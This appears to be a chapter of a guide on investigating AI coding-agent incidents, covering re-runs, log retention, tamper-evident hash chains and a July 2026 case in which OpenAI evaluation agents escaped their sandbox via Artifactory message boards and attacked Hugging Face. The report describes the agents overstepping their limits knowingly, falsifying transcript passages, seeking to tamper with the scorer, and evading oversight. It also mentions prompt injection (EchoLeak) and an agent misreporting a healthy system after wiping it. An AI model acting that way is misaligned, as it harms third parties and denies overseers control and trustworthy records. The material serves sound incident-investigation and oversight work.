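The restored machine may differ from the original in something nobody thought to save. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent in an environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and checked that the copies were identical. At a failure rate of 5%, the restored run still diverged from the original in 9 of the 24, and at 20% it diverged in 20 of them.

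The snapshot had left out the current position in the random number sequence, so different tool calls failed after it was restored. Five restored copies of the same state always matched, so comparing them would never have revealed the problem. Saving the position fixed it. Every run had the same final result, but only because the script retried each failed call. A language model might have done something else after a failure.

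A restored coding session is more likely to be missing an environment variable or a background process. Repeating the agent's earlier read-only commands on the restored machine and comparing the output with the log will catch some of these gaps. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and require each result to match byte for byte, but their environment was designed to make that possible.

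The model and its context are harder to restore. Without the system prompt, the investigator has to guess at instructions that may have mattered. Crane, for example, could say only that the rules his agent quoted were consistent with what Cursor documents. If the provider has retired the model, a re-run on its successor shows only how the successor behaves. Even when the model is still available, the investigator can't edit one sentence of its reasoning if the log holds only an encrypted copy, so experiments like those of Macar and colleagues need a model with readable reasoning text. If the log lacks even the encrypted copy, the model restarts without the reasoning it had done before step t.

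Outside services change too, sometimes because of the incident. Railway now keeps volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours, and Replit has started separating development databases from production ones. An agent that reads the current documentation or calls the current service will find something different from what the original agent found. Recorded responses help, but they cover only the calls that the original agent made, and a re-run that takes a new path will soon make others.

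Even a perfectly restored session may not produce the same text twice. Models usually pick each token with some randomness. Even with that turned off, the output can vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The order of additions inside a model can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and that may change all the text after it.

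Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable responses matched, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is small, and they couldn't tell where in the service the difference arose. Still, a single re-run without a deletion doesn't refute anything. The comparison in the worked example remains valid despite this variation because it uses rates and doesn't require any two runs to match. Alternating the two kinds of run is sensible, so that any change on the provider's side during the experiment affects both.

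An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A disposable machine can look artificial, with a nearly empty home directory, placeholder passwords and a clock that doesn't match the dates in the files. An agent that takes the setting for a test might be more careful than usual, or less careful because it assumes nothing is real. Either reaction could hide the effect of the change, and comparing the two kinds of run doesn't remove the problem because both use the same artificial machine. Realistic copies of the files reduce the risk. Investigators can also search any readable reasoning for remarks about being tested.

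Sometimes the control runs never produce the destructive command. With 0 deletions in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the agent deletes the volume in one run out of a hundred, there is a 61% chance of seeing no deletions in 50 runs. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by keeping only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts, but an investigator can't choose which incident to investigate. Zero deletions may mean that the restored session is missing something, or that the agent rarely deletes the volume and happened to do so on a machine with a valid token. More runs would help distinguish these explanations, but would take more time and tokens.

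## Keeping logs complete, unaltered and available

All the methods described so far, including counterfactual re-runs, need a log that still exists and that nobody has altered. Session logs often disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a cleanup setting nobody knew about. Deliberate alteration is a separate problem because an altered log can still look complete.

### Logs that expire

By default, Claude Code deletes the logs of terminal sessions once they are more than 30 days old. According to Anthropic, users can change this period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has normally kept sessions from the Claude desktop app regardless of age.

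Anthropic explains that the deletion runs in the background while someone is using Claude Code, so an idle machine keeps its old logs until the next launch. If a company notices six weeks after a session that a database table is missing, someone who opens Claude Code to look for the session may trigger the deletion of its log. Copying the whole `~/.claude` folder first avoids this. In some sessions Claude also keeps helper scripts in a temporary folder, which the operating system may clear at a restart, so that folder needs to be copied before anyone reboots.

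rikk3rt, in *Show HN*, describes how Claude Code deleted research notes and plans through a symbolic link when the user's backup hadn't run for a month. The user recovered more than 80 files from the logs of over 20 conversations. Another reader pointed out that this can work only while the logs exist, which by default means 30 days. rikk3rt had already changed the setting to 9,999 days.

Codex has had an archive command since June 2026. According to *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026), archiving keeps the full log but hides the session from the usual list. If someone deletes the log file by hand, an entry remains in Codex's database, so an investigator can at least see that the session existed.

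Providers may also hold copies, but a customer can't assume that a provider will hand them over. The retention periods below come from Vaughan, GitHub, Anthropic's *Data usage* and its pages on local files, and OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*.

| Record | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code terminal sessions, on disk | 30 days |
| Claude desktop app sessions, on disk | No age limit since version 2.1.248, with some exceptions |
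| Anthropic's servers, business customers | 30 days; no storage under a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic's servers, personal plans | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training on the data |
| Archived Codex sessions, on disk | Until someone deletes them |
| Codex chats that a user has deleted | Up to 30 days on OpenAI's systems, with exceptions for legal, safety and training purposes |
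| Copilot CLI sessions synced to GitHub | GitHub's copy survives deletion of the local files |

### Logs with parts missing

A saved log can be missing some of the output from the commands an agent ran. In *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a user of Cursor's command-line tool reports that it cuts shell output to 20,000 characters and saves the rest to a separate file only if the output exceeds 40,000. A test run that prints 30,000 characters therefore loses a third of them, while one that prints 50,000 loses none. The user found the fault in a version from June 2026. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed it and suggested sending the output of long commands to a file.

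According to Anthropic, Claude Code can save an oversized tool result as a separate file and leave a reference to it in the conversation, so an investigator has to copy those files along with the log. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* includes a Codex setting for how many tokens to store from each tool result. Anthropic also notes that traces exported from Claude Code record output only from tool calls that return successfully, even with tool content turned on. They therefore lack the output of calls that raise an error, which is often what the investigator most needs.

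Claude Code's log keeps the messages that compaction removes from the context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't reload them when someone resumes the session, so an investigator should read the log file rather than rely on the resumed conversation. *claude code session continuation* reports that a compacted conversation sometimes continues in a new file.

A team using Codex or Cursor can check whether its version keeps early messages in the log after compaction. The team can type an unusual phrase at the start of a trial session, continue until compaction occurs, and then search the log for the phrase. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex can also run a script just before each compaction. A team could use this script to copy the log.

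### Sessions missing from the list

The Claude desktop app stores sessions separately for each account and lists only the active account's sessions. Arthur describes a Windows machine where the app showed 69 of 715 sessions. The user had six account folders, two of which they had forgotten.

The session list in Claude Code's terminal version can also be out of date. In *Upstream comment posted on anthropics/claude-code#25032*, cybersader (2026) found a 59 MB log that the list showed as nine messages from January, although the user had worked in that session until April. The list relied on a separate index, and on that machine the indexes of 14 projects were out of date, one by 93 days. cybersader suspected that the index misses updates when Claude Code closes abruptly, but had not tested this.

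In *Agents panel / right sidebar lost session list*, a Cursor user lost their whole session list while trying to make the program faster. A reply suggested that the user had cleared or corrupted the database that held the list, and said that Cursor had no built-in way to rebuild it. The transcripts survived, as they did in the earlier case of the single missing Cursor session.

Claude Code omits some sessions from its list by design, including those that a script started with `claude -p`. An unattended overnight job may well be one of them, so investigators should search the log folders directly. This search won't find every session, because users can turn off transcripts. Exported events or a system trace may then be the only evidence that a session took place.

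A destructive command can also delete the session log. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI and Cursor all store session logs under the user's home directory by default, so the command that ended in `~/` in December 2025 targeted the agent's logs as well as the user's documents. If the harness keeps running after such a deletion, it may start a new log file. When the first record in a file refers to an earlier record that is missing, the file may have lost its beginning, or the session may have continued from another file.

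### A log the agent can edit

An agent that can delete its log can usually edit it too. Claude Code's logs are plain text, and Anthropic states that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Those permissions don't stop the agent, because it normally runs under the account that owns the files.

In the invented session about old build output, the agent requested `rm -rf build data`. One more command could have removed the word `data` from that record. The harness would have logged that command too, but a background process could have deleted the entry after the session ended and relinked the records on either side. A reader would then see an apparently intact log in which the agent had deleted only what the user asked it to.

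None of the accidental deletions described so far shows any sign that the agent tampered with its log. But investigators did find falsified entries after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, so an orderly log doesn't rule out tampering. People can edit the file too, including a developer who wants to hide that they approved the command. A log is therefore much stronger evidence if neither the agent's account nor the user's could change it after the event.

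### Copying records as they are made

The simplest way to protect a log is to copy each record to another machine as soon as it is written. An investigator can then compare the two copies and look for the cause of any difference.

Anthropic suggests using a hook to archive the transcript when a session ends. This protects the transcript from later deletion, but doesn't help if the agent deletes its log during the session or the machine crashes. Claude Code's export is better suited to these cases because it produces a separate event for the decision on each tool call. The decision comes before the command runs, and with tool details turned on, its event contains the full shell command.

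Exporters usually send events in batches, so a crash can still lose the last few seconds of the log. A team that can't accept that risk could use a hook that runs before each tool call and waits until the logging server confirms that it has stored the request. Every command would then be recorded on the server before it ran, but the agent would work more slowly and would have to stop whenever the server was down.

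The agent must not be able to turn the export off. Claude Code ignores export destinations in a repository's settings file, but that file can still turn the export off unless the launch environment or the company's managed settings determine whether it is on. An agent that edits the file could therefore stop the next session's export. According to OpenAI, Codex ignores all of a project's export settings.

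The copies on the receiving server also need protection. The agent's machine should have a credential that can add records but can't change or delete them. Otherwise an agent that found the credential, as the PocketOS agent found a Railway token, could delete the copies. Append-only storage enforces this limit on the server. Some cloud services can apply it for a fixed period even to the account's own administrators. Linux has an append-only attribute for ordinary files, but anyone with root access can remove it.

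### Hash chaining

Sending complete logs elsewhere can be expensive or break a confidentiality rule. Hash chaining lets an operator detect later changes to the logs while sending only a short number for each record.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous hash:

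```text
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

Here r_i is the text of record i, H is the hash function, and || means joining the two pieces. Because h_{i-1} depends on all the earlier records, h_i does too.

SHA-256 hashes are 64 characters long when written out, so this example uses a much weaker function that can be checked by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of characters in the record (including spaces), and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 00.

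| Record | Original text | Original hash | Altered text | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | 02 | `ls` | 02 |
| 2 | `rm -rf build data` | 31 | `rm -rf build` | 26 |
| 3 | `git status` | 27 | `git status` | 92 |

For record 3 the original calculation is 7 × 31 + 10 = 227, which becomes 27.

Suppose someone removes `data` from record 2 but leaves the stored hashes alone. Recalculating record 2's hash gives 26, which doesn't match the 31 in the file. If the person also updated the hashes of records 2 and 3, the altered file would pass this check. But if another machine had received record 3's original hash, 27, when the harness wrote the record, comparing it with the new value, 92, would reveal the change. The same comparison would reveal the deletion of record 3, because the last hash in the file would then be 31 instead of 27.

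The protection covers records only up to the last hash that left the machine. If the other machine had received only 02, the agent could alter records 2 and 3 and recalculate their hashes undetected. Each new hash should therefore be sent immediately, which adds little traffic because a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes. Whoever holds the hashes can detect a change but can't restore the original text, so a team that also wants to recover lost records needs a full copy.

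Each record's `parentUuid` field in Claude Code also contains the ID of the record before it. But these IDs aren't calculated from the records' contents, so they stay the same when someone edits the text.

A valid chain also doesn't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it. An agent that controls the logging program can supply a false record, which the chain will then protect from changes. The chain protects honest mistakes in the same way. Wisp's agent reported that production was healthy just after wiping it, and hash chaining would have shown only that nobody had changed that report since.

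### Secrets in the log

A complete log is also a security risk. When Claude Code reads a password in a file or in a command's output, it writes the password to the log unencrypted. The log also contains source code, and it may contain customers' names and addresses if the agent queried a live database. *Codex CLI Session Archiving* (Vaughan, 2026) mentions a report that Codex creates its log files with permissions that let every account on a Unix machine read them. Copying logs to a central server protects them from the agent, but it puts the secrets of many projects in one place.

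Redaction removes sensitive text before others can read it. Programs commonly do this by searching for patterns, such as the prefix a company puts on its access keys. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic removes known patterns for keys and tokens but uploads source code and other content unchanged. A pattern search can easily miss a customer's address or an ordinary word used as a password.

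Redaction can also remove evidence. In the PocketOS case, an investigator would want to know whether the agent used the token from the unrelated file for the deletion. If both places in the log contain only `[REDACTED]`, the investigator can't tell. Replacing each secret with its own label, such as `TOKEN_A`, shows where the same token appears without revealing it. Redaction also affects file recovery, because a settings file rebuilt from a redacted log won't work until someone puts the missing values back.

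Redacting a record after hashing it breaks the chain. One solution is to redact first, which means nobody can recover the removed text later. Another is to hash each record separately and chain the results:

```text
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || H(r_i))
```

The team can then delete the text of one record, keep its hash, and still check all the other records. A short record needs random text added before hashing, or someone could hash guesses at its contents until one matched. Anthropic gives the same reason for not exporting a hash of a company's settings by default.

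Restricting who can read the logs leaves their text intact but can slow an investigation. A small security team may be able to open the central logs while the developers who know the project can't. If files were lost, the delay can make them harder to recover, because the disk stays in use. A reasonable compromise is to give the developers a redacted copy at once and the full log when they have particular questions.

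A short retention period limits how much a thief could steal, but it also removes the records of any damage noticed after the period ends. A team can reduce this loss by suspending deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. In *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, however, a user asks OpenAI for permanent deletion of cloud sessions and for a private mode. Neither request is unreasonable, but an investigator can do little with a session that its user deleted before anyone noticed the damage.

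### What developers and deployers should keep

A company that runs a coding agent doesn't control all the records about it. The provider has the raw reasoning text and knows what changed between versions of the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend what the developers of agents and the organisations that deploy them should put in an incident report, and what they should keep in case an investigator asks:

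| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with timestamps and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, links to public documentation | Documents on design and training, and a record of changes for each version |
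| Tools | Version, abilities, instructions and access requirements of each tool | What the agent tried to do with the tool, how it got access, what errors arose, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same model version and runtime environment to reconstruct what happened. This would remove one of the main obstacles to a re-run, which is that the model may have been retired or altered. The record of a tool's state would be just as useful after a deletion, because it would show what a volume or folder contained before the agent touched it.

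Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer when an agent works in a risky setting, for example with access to a user's accounts. By that reasoning, logs of sessions with access to a production database should be kept for more than 30 days. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. For a coding agent, the local log may still exist, so customers with such an agreement have more reason to protect it.

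EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the need for fuller records. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential information. The public advisories describe what happened, but they don't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the reasoning text to tell which it was.

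The paper doesn't test whether investigators who had all this material would reach better conclusions. It also acknowledges that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. A company is unlikely to hand over raw reasoning text or training documents after a customer loses a database, unless a contract or law requires it.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep those it controls. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different rule.

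These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

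An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside both groups, because general software development isn't on the list. The classification depends on what the system is for, so an agent could be high-risk if a company used it as a safety component in running an electricity grid, or to evaluate employees' performance. An agent doesn't become high-risk merely by helping to write recruitment software, although the finished software may be high-risk. If an agent fell under the Act, Claude Code's 30-day default would be too short for any logs that the six-month rule covered.

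The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, providers would report the chain of events behind an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it. An agent deleting a developer's files would not usually count as a serious incident, so in the typical case the Act doesn't oblige anyone to have kept the log.

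## Investigating thousands of sessions: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents used Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet. There they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

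The earlier cases each involved one session or a few. In this one, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and many of their session logs ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a log of two million tokens, and 65 working years to read 1,300 logs of that length. The investigators had to work out what had happened from a set of logs too large for any of them to read in full.

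### Three sets of records

Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents had broken in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents read the log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

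Hugging Face first tried hosted commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox (an isolated machine for running programs) that the agents had used during the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with 7,677 actions on 11 July.

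OpenAI had the records of its own infrastructure, including security alerts, changes to Artifactory and files that the agents had stored with an outside company. It also had the agents' messages and transcripts, which it let three outside researchers examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

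| Records | Useful for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 actions recovered by Hugging Face | What the attackers did, and when | Which company's model it was, and why it acted |
| OpenAI's infrastructure records | Alerts, compromised accounts and stolen credentials | The agents' reasons |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | How the agents shared discoveries and divided up work | Messages exchanged elsewhere |
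| About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text | What each agent was trying to do | Exact times, and some missing stretches |

The number of agents is hard to judge from actions alone. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face refers to "the agent", though it may be using the singular loosely. Wijk and colleagues, who could see each agent's transcript, estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

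### Connecting the two investigations

At first, neither company realised that it held half of the evidence. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity in Artifactory led OpenAI's security staff to an ExploitGym run, but they still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

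OpenAI's staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with the outside company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

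If the credentials were among those exposed on the internet, they would have been weak evidence on their own, since a second attacker could have found them there. An OpenAI server name and a shared storage account are much harder to explain by coincidence. The Wisp reconstruction also relied on agreement between independent records.

OpenAI had been close to the problem weeks earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board in Artifactory, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Two later alerts brought the company closer still:

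| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of its research network; responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory had crashed; responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, saved its storage, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
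| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation |

OpenAI dates its detection of the July activity to 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. The June responders had correctly identified the agents, the evaluation and the message board. Yet OpenAI states that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or its significance. The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed weaknesses in Artifactory, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages there.

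Someone had to compare the June and July findings and ask why agents kept attacking the same server. More logging would not have solved this problem. Keeping ExploitGym switched off until someone had an answer would probably have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that carried it out came from runs that began on or after 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

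On 6 July, as part of its repairs, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory that lacked the messages on the earlier board. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, saw only one transcript from before the switch. The old messages may survive in the storage that OpenAI saved, but the investigators didn't work from it.

### Six days on site

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had planned only the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, and started it with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts. The full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

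The main doubt was whether the early transcripts covered every agent involved. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This search would have missed any agent that had helped in a way it didn't cover, and the selected transcripts might not show that anything was missing.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched for the same fifteen and found six, so the first search had missed half of the transcripts it could have found. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack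 and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the location of the main message board. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action, often because part of the agent's transcript was missing, and they could not explain the remaining message.

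Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this final set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. "Well over" is slightly too strong, because with one miss in a sample of 100, the true share could be about 95%. The test also starts from messages on the main board, so it can't find an agent that took part without posting there. The transcripts from the first two visits reduce that risk because OpenAI had selected them by other signs.

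A small team can check its own records the same way. It could take a random sample of file changes from Git, try to match each one to a saved session, and count those it can't match. It's important to start from the file changes, because counting the saved sessions wouldn't show how many are missing.

### Delegating the reading

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the filters that block cybersecurity work, which had hindered both the investigators and Hugging Face.

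The core of the method was a sweep, which looks for one kind of behaviour in every transcript. A sweep for agents that thought of warning a human, for example, went through these steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in sections small enough for its context window. For each section it listed the entries that best matched the description, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
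2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It went back to the transcripts for context and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read the report and checked some of the passages themselves.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the final set. The sweep about warning a human returned ten hits. Only three to six were real, and the agent didn't go on to warn anyone in any of those. A person can easily check ten hits, but the figure of about 700 attackers also comes from a sweep, and checking that many transcripts by hand would have taken far longer than they had.

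Small changes in the description of a behavior can produce very different counts. The sweep for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts found at least 20%. Earlier versions, which were less strict and also counted some ways of tampering with the scoring, found about 50%. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should include its definition.

A sweep can also miss cases of the behavior it is meant to find. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified passages. An early sweep for deception missed these, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit. They then added a dedicated sweep, but even that missed a case they knew about. They looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none, but they couldn't rule them out. Hash chaining would not have exposed the falsified passages, because they were already false when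 the harness recorded them.

Wijk and colleagues say their analysis agents were often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often buried the main finding. Reading was still the bottleneck, because the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several sweeps.

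The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

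GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had made up about 5% of the attacking agents and the investigators were relying on it to report what those agents had done. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. As a check, they could have repeated a few sweeps with another developer's model. GLM-5.2, for instance, can run on local machines, so the transcripts would not have had to leave OpenAI.

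Some of the results are much better supported than others. OpenAI independently repeated the message tracing, and the investigators could test their estimated times against known ones. But the accounts of individual agents often rest on an AI-written summary that nobody compared with the whole transcript.

### Working out the times

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, with nothing for the actions in between. The investigators recovered many times from the contents. An agent sometimes runs `date`, which prints the current time, or receives a web page with the time in its header. Each such result fixes the time of one step. For a step between two fixed points, they assumed that all steps took equally long:

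```text
time of step = t1 + (t2 - t1) × (steps since t1) / (steps from t1 to t2)
```

Suppose step 100 took place at 14:00 and step 140 at 14:20. Step 110 is a quarter of the way between them, so the estimate is 14:05. But if a slow command at step 105 took 15 of the 20 minutes, step 110 really happened at about 14:16.

To measure the error, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests understate the method's error, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easiest. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the investigators had read the time directly from tool results, and these times were accurate to within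 seconds. They had estimated the other ten from known times before and after the action, and these estimates were within a few minutes.

That is accurate enough to show the attack growing from hour to hour on 11 July, but not to determine which of two agents made a discovery first if they acted a minute apart. The method would also work on an ordinary session log that has lost its timestamps, if some of the tool results contain the time.

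### What depended on the raw reasoning

The investigators could establish most of the sequence of events from the messages and commands, but to work out the agents' motives they relied heavily on reasoning text that OpenAI's customers never receive.

Hugging Face had inferred from the attackers' actions that they wanted to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues came to a somewhat different view after having an analysis agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer, the program that would grade them, or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%.

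Both motives were common, and Hugging Face was at least partly right. The figures make the ranking look more certain than it is, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Reasoning text also explains some behaviour that looks pointless from the outside. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a flag, which is secret data that shows it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without a break-in. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI would have accepted these flags, but the agents still spent days on far more ambitious ways to cheat. According to their reasoning, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Messages on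 the board mention this belief only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues found many statements in which agents acknowledged that they lacked permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents that expressed ethical doubts usually carried on. This is much stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than anything in the accidental deletions described earlier. The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this behavior, so it is less clear how common it was.

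The sweep established that agents rarely wrote about warning a human. They may have considered it more often, since the hint experiments showed that models can leave things out of their reasoning text. The text was also hard to interpret because much of it was in clipped phrases, and in several paraphrases the investigators marked words whose meaning they had guessed.

They could not test any of these explanations by re-running the sessions, because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and had closed it even to its own researchers. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think that such tasks pushed agents into cheating. Closing off the model was a sensible safety measure, but it meant that nobody could test this idea by giving the same model only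 solvable tasks.

### Who controlled the investigation

Before the first visit, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of ExploitGym. OpenAI had asked for the question about ExploitGym. It also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover the safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident or its plans for preventing another.

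OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited them to thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. They could describe the terms of their access and say whether a redaction mattered. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

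The investigators took no payment apart from the API credits, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more data each time they reported a gap. They also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Others doubt that an investigation on these terms can be independent enough. Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. The two experts want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting independent accountability and asked whether it had withheld information from METR and Redwood. He also asked how the company had failed to notice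 nearly 20,000 covert messages that, according to the letter, its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions.

The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions. The investigators read all of the reasoning text, though they could publish only part of it. But the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI, and no outsider with a mandate to question the company's response has checked it. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

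Shortly before the first visit, METR had set out proposals for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. Companies would track incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across four companies. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access the investigators had.

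| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
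| Retraining without some of the data, to see whether the behaviour changes | Out of scope |
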